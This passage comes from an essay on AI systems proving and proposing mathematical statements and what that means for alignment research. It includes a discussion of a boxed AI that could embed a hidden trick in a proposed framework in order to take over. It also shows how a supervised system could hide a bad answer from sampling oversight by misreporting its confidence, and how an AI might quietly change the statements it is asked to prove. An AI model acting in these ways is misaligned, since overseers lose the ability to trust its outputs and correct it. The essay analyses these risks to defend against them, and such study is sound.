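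Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, are much less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They divide research tasks into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy ones, where they don't. But the final product of alignment research is an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming, and producing it involves fuzzy tasks at which human judgment is systematically wrong. These include deciding whether a measurable stand-in, such as an honesty test, reflects what people care about, and how much related pieces of evidence prove together.

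They expect automation to make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Other sciences correct bad judgments by trying things and seeing what fails, as physicists did when they gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In alignment, a wrong estimate could lead people to release a dangerous AI before anyone notices the mistake.

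Lean protects against very little of this. Suppose an AI proves 20 lemmas about oversight, and all of them assume that the supervised AI can't predict which answers people will read, as the supervisor theorem does. All 20 proofs may be correct, but a reader who counts them as 20 separate reasons for confidence will be badly wrong if the assumption fails.

The natural latents work partly supports both sides. Two theorists were stuck on the missing lemma for months and came to doubt their definitions, so faster proofs would have helped with the conceptual work, as Carlsmith hopes. But proving the conjecture did not show that the concepts inside a neural network are natural latents. Deciding what would count as evidence for that is a fuzzy task, and improving the constant does not make it easier.

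## Do humans still choose what matters when AI also proposes the statements?

When people delegate lemmas to AI, they still decide which statements are worth proving. In 2026, physicists and mathematicians began letting AI systems make part of that decision.

### A formula that a model guessed

Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to collide and produce other particles. For gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, the simplest part of this amplitude is zero, according to a textbook argument, when one gluon spins one way and all the others spin the opposite way. In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, working with OpenAI, showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

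Physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expression for six had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. It then spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number n of gluons. The formula is a product of n − 2 factors, so the six-gluon case has four factors instead of 32 terms. Each factor is the average of two signs, so each factor, and therefore the whole amplitude, can only be 1, 0 or −1.

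OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that another version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked the formula by hand against a method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and several laws that these amplitudes must obey. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who was not an author, said he had long thought computers might be able to take over the "fiddly" job of finding simple formulas.

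The physicists chose the special alignment, building on work from the early 2000s. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that the model did not identify where to look. Before the model made its guess, the physicists had defined the question so precisely that it had only one right answer.

### Searching a whole field for problems

A system called FAR needs only the name of a field. Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles pour trouver et résoudre des problèmes*, a French news report, describes a trial in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and discrete structures:

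| Stage | Number | Who selected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at the start | 51,110 | |
| Papers in combinatorics | 5,245 | FAR, after people named the field |
| Possible open problems in them | 6,453 | FAR |
| Problems that still seemed open | 4,717 | FAR |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 | FAR |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 | AI agents |
| Answers interesting enough for mathematicians | 77 | FAR |
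| Answers that the authors checked | 15 | People |

All 15 were correct, although somebody had obtained one of them a few months earlier. FAR found its problems in papers that people had written, so a mathematician had thought each question worth asking. But FAR decided which answers were interesting, and nobody will know whether mathematicians would have picked the same 77 unless somebody reads the other 521 that passed review.

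OpenAI's October release was on a similar scale, with about 4,000 attempts at published open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 90 of the solved problems among the "top 500" in all of mathematics, but AI systems made that ranking. A person's choice of which problem to try first matters much less when a company can try every published one.

An AI could also invent its own problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sketches an agent that picks a theorem, tries to prove it within a time limit, stores whatever it learns and starts again. Nobody knows what such an agent should try to maximize, and it also has to find problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. The physicist Matt Strassler is less cautious about his own field. In a post that Planet Musings (2026) reprinted, he expects AI to do most of the work and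 probably to produce "some or most of the ideas".

### Why mathematicians care who chooses

Lauren Williams of *First Proof* told the Washington Post that people wrongly imagine "a box of conjectures" from which mathematicians draw one and try to prove it. She said a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on earth, but that question probably isn't interesting (Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Good questions are also slow to produce. Abouzaid and colleagues, who include Williams, estimate that a typical mathematician creates and answers only a few questions a year like those in *First Proof*.

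Mathematicians often choose a question for the ideas they expect an answer to bring, but a company may prefer one that shows off its model. Scientific American found this concern in a statement by mathematicians about AI. Peter Scholze gives an example involving elliptic curves, a type of equation whose "rank" measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A record curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation. The newer records, of rank 30 and 31, came with only equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

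In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard compares his colleagues' reactions to AI with the stages of grief. Scholze refuses to use AI. A postdoc is considering leaving research. A PhD student had been stuck on a lemma, and when ChatGPT proved it on the first attempt, the student wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field.

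People who delegate problems to AI can also miss out on the struggle that teaches them which problems are worth choosing. Yuen says his years working on quantum parallel repetition were important because they taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems. He now wonders what he will do once AI has answered the handful of favorite problems he has thought about for 15 years, because "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem".

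Idrissi finds no good reason to let a machine prove a supporting result such as Lemma 3.2 but not a main result such as Theorem A. If he is right, restricting AI to small supporting results does not keep people in control, and they can do so only by deciding what the theorems should be about.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions, and stop placing primary value on being the first to prove something, especially when an AI could supply the argument with little work. While the field adjusts, departments may let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. The report does not give a reason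 for this, but a company might soon solve a problem that an applicant planned to work on for years.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which mathematicians get no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce. They would still get credit for choosing problems and creating concepts, but if AI systems learned to choose problems well, they would lose credit for that too. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, insists that humans must remain the judges of a result's value. That is a decision about how mathematicians should work, and it could stand even if AI became better at judging.

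### An AI that suggests theorems about AI

A badly chosen question in mathematics mostly wastes time, but in alignment theory people may build an AI according to the resulting theorem. For this reason Bob, in the dialogue about the provability oracle, refused to let Alice's boxed AI suggest theorems. He feared that if it proposed a framework for other AIs, the framework could contain a hidden decision-theoretic trick that would let the boxed AI take over.

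He names some tricks that researchers already know. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for obeying, and an agent that multiplies rewards by probabilities obeys no matter how unlikely the promise is. An agent that gives in to blackmail gives others a reason to threaten it. A framework could have weaknesses like these and still satisfy a correct theorem, since a theorem guarantees only what it states.

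Bob's argument is about how much the AI can influence. If people fix the theorem in advance, the AI decides only whether to return a proof, which is one bit. If people would accept any of 1,000 theorems the AI suggests, its choice among them carries about 10 bits, and a framework several pages long can carry thousands. More importantly, all of those bits concern the design of future AIs.

The theorem about a supervisor who samples an AI's answers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are bad and the supervisor has time to read 20. Random sampling finds 0.2 bad answers on average. An AI might suggest having the supervised system report how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that the supervisor can read the most doubtful ones. If the system reports a 50 percent chance of error for 20 answers and no chance of error for the rest, and its reports are accurate, the supervisor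 will find 10 bad answers on average.

This gives a true theorem and a fiftyfold improvement. But a system can hide a particular bad answer by reporting that it is certain about it, because the supervisor will then never read it. Random sampling would have had at least a 2 percent chance of catching it. The AI that suggested the scheme need not have intended harm, because a fiftyfold improvement is what most people would ask for.

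Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Washington Post that current models are weak at understanding why they are doing something, and that they "don't have broader agendas". That is a limitation for a mathematician. Bob would find it reassuring, though he was worried about much more capable systems.

### When reading the statement is enough

The natural reply to Bob is that people can read a suggested theorem and reject it. This would probably work in the supervisor example, because the theorem has to state that the reports are accurate, and a careful theorist would ask what happens if the system lies. Theorists already judge one another's proposals this way.

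Inspection worked well for the gluon formula because the physicists had calculated the answers for up to six gluons before the model suggested a formula. A wrong guess would probably have disagreed with those answers, and a right one could not have steered the physicists, since the amplitude has only one value in each case. Intermediate lemmas inside a proof, like those in the Fermat project, need even less inspection.

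A framework for AI design is harder to inspect because many different frameworks could satisfy a correct theorem. Readers can examine the framework the AI proposes, but not a better one it left out. They also have to recognize flaws that may be new. Before anyone had thought of Pascal's mugging, a careful reader could have approved a framework that was vulnerable to it.

A proof also doesn't show that a framework describes real systems. Strassler makes the same point about physics: an AI might invent seven theories of quantum gravity, but only experiments can show whether any of them fits our universe. Physicists can run those experiments without much danger, but testing a flawed framework on a very capable AI might itself cause harm.

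Reading an AI-suggested statement is enough when people already trust its definitions, can test it against something the AI did not supply, and would lose only time if it turned out to be a poor choice. Many supporting lemmas meet these conditions, but a proposal for training or supervising the next generation of AI usually fails the last one.

### Giving the AI part of the choice

Researchers have several options between setting every statement themselves and accepting whatever an AI suggests. The most restrictive is to have people state the claims and let the AI only look for counterexamples. People then keep control of the definitions, and false lemmas are caught early. This approach also suited the models of mid-2026. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, Gowers (2026) observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples.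 That had changed by October. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, so limiting AI to counterexamples would now rule out most of what it can do.

The refute-only rule also permits more than it seems to. Gowers points out that even Vinogradov's theorem about sums of three primes can be rephrased as the refutation of a claim about all numbers. Similarly, a theorist might ask an AI to refute the claim that no training rule has a certain safety property, and the counterexample would be a training rule that the AI designed. The rule limits the AI's influence only if people learn from the counterexamples without building them.

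An AI can also choose which counterexample to show. If theorists repair a definition after each counterexample, the order of the counterexamples affects the final definition. Asking several unrelated models, or asking for the simplest counterexample each time, would reduce the AI's influence.

A second option is to let the AI strengthen or weaken a statement that a person wrote. When AI systems repeatedly lowered the constant in the natural latents theorem, people could judge each improvement at a glance because only one number changed. Weaker versions can also be valuable. One paper in OpenAI's October release proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite that paper.

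The AI may change the statement to make its own work easier. *QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for proving research problems, lists this among the failures its designers had to guard against, and the system checks the statement word by word for changes. When changes are allowed and the AI claims to have strengthened a lemma, it should also prove that the new version implies the old one, which Lean can check. For the supervisor theorem, this would confirm that the original result still follows when a looser condition replaces independent draws.

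A weakened lemma is harder to judge. Lean can check whether the old version implies the new one, but not whether the new one is still worth having. An extra assumption is especially easy to accept because it may look like a technicality, as with the few words "the reports are accurate" in the supervisor example.

Letting the AI propose statements and having people select from them gives the AI the most influence of any option, because people can choose only from the list they see. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that helps with ideas and theory building as well as proofs, and reports that in early tests the system helped researchers identify new research directions. This includes help with thinking up theorems, the work that Bob thought a theorem-proving box would leave untouched.

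Theorists could weaken AI's influence on their choices by writing down what they want from a theorem before they see suggestions, and by asking models from different companies for competing lists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the opposite arrangement, in which working mathematicians propose open problems and an editorial board keeps only those that are at least "moderately interesting". But the board accepts a problem only if a computer can check the solution, so the limits of machine verification still restrict what people can select.

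For alignment theory, a reasonable compromise would be to let AI freely propose lemmas using definitions that people have written, and to treat any new definition or training scheme it suggests as an untrusted proposal. Theorists would then get the most help with statements whose terms they have already settled, and much less with the definitions themselves, where fields such as agent foundations have been stuck.
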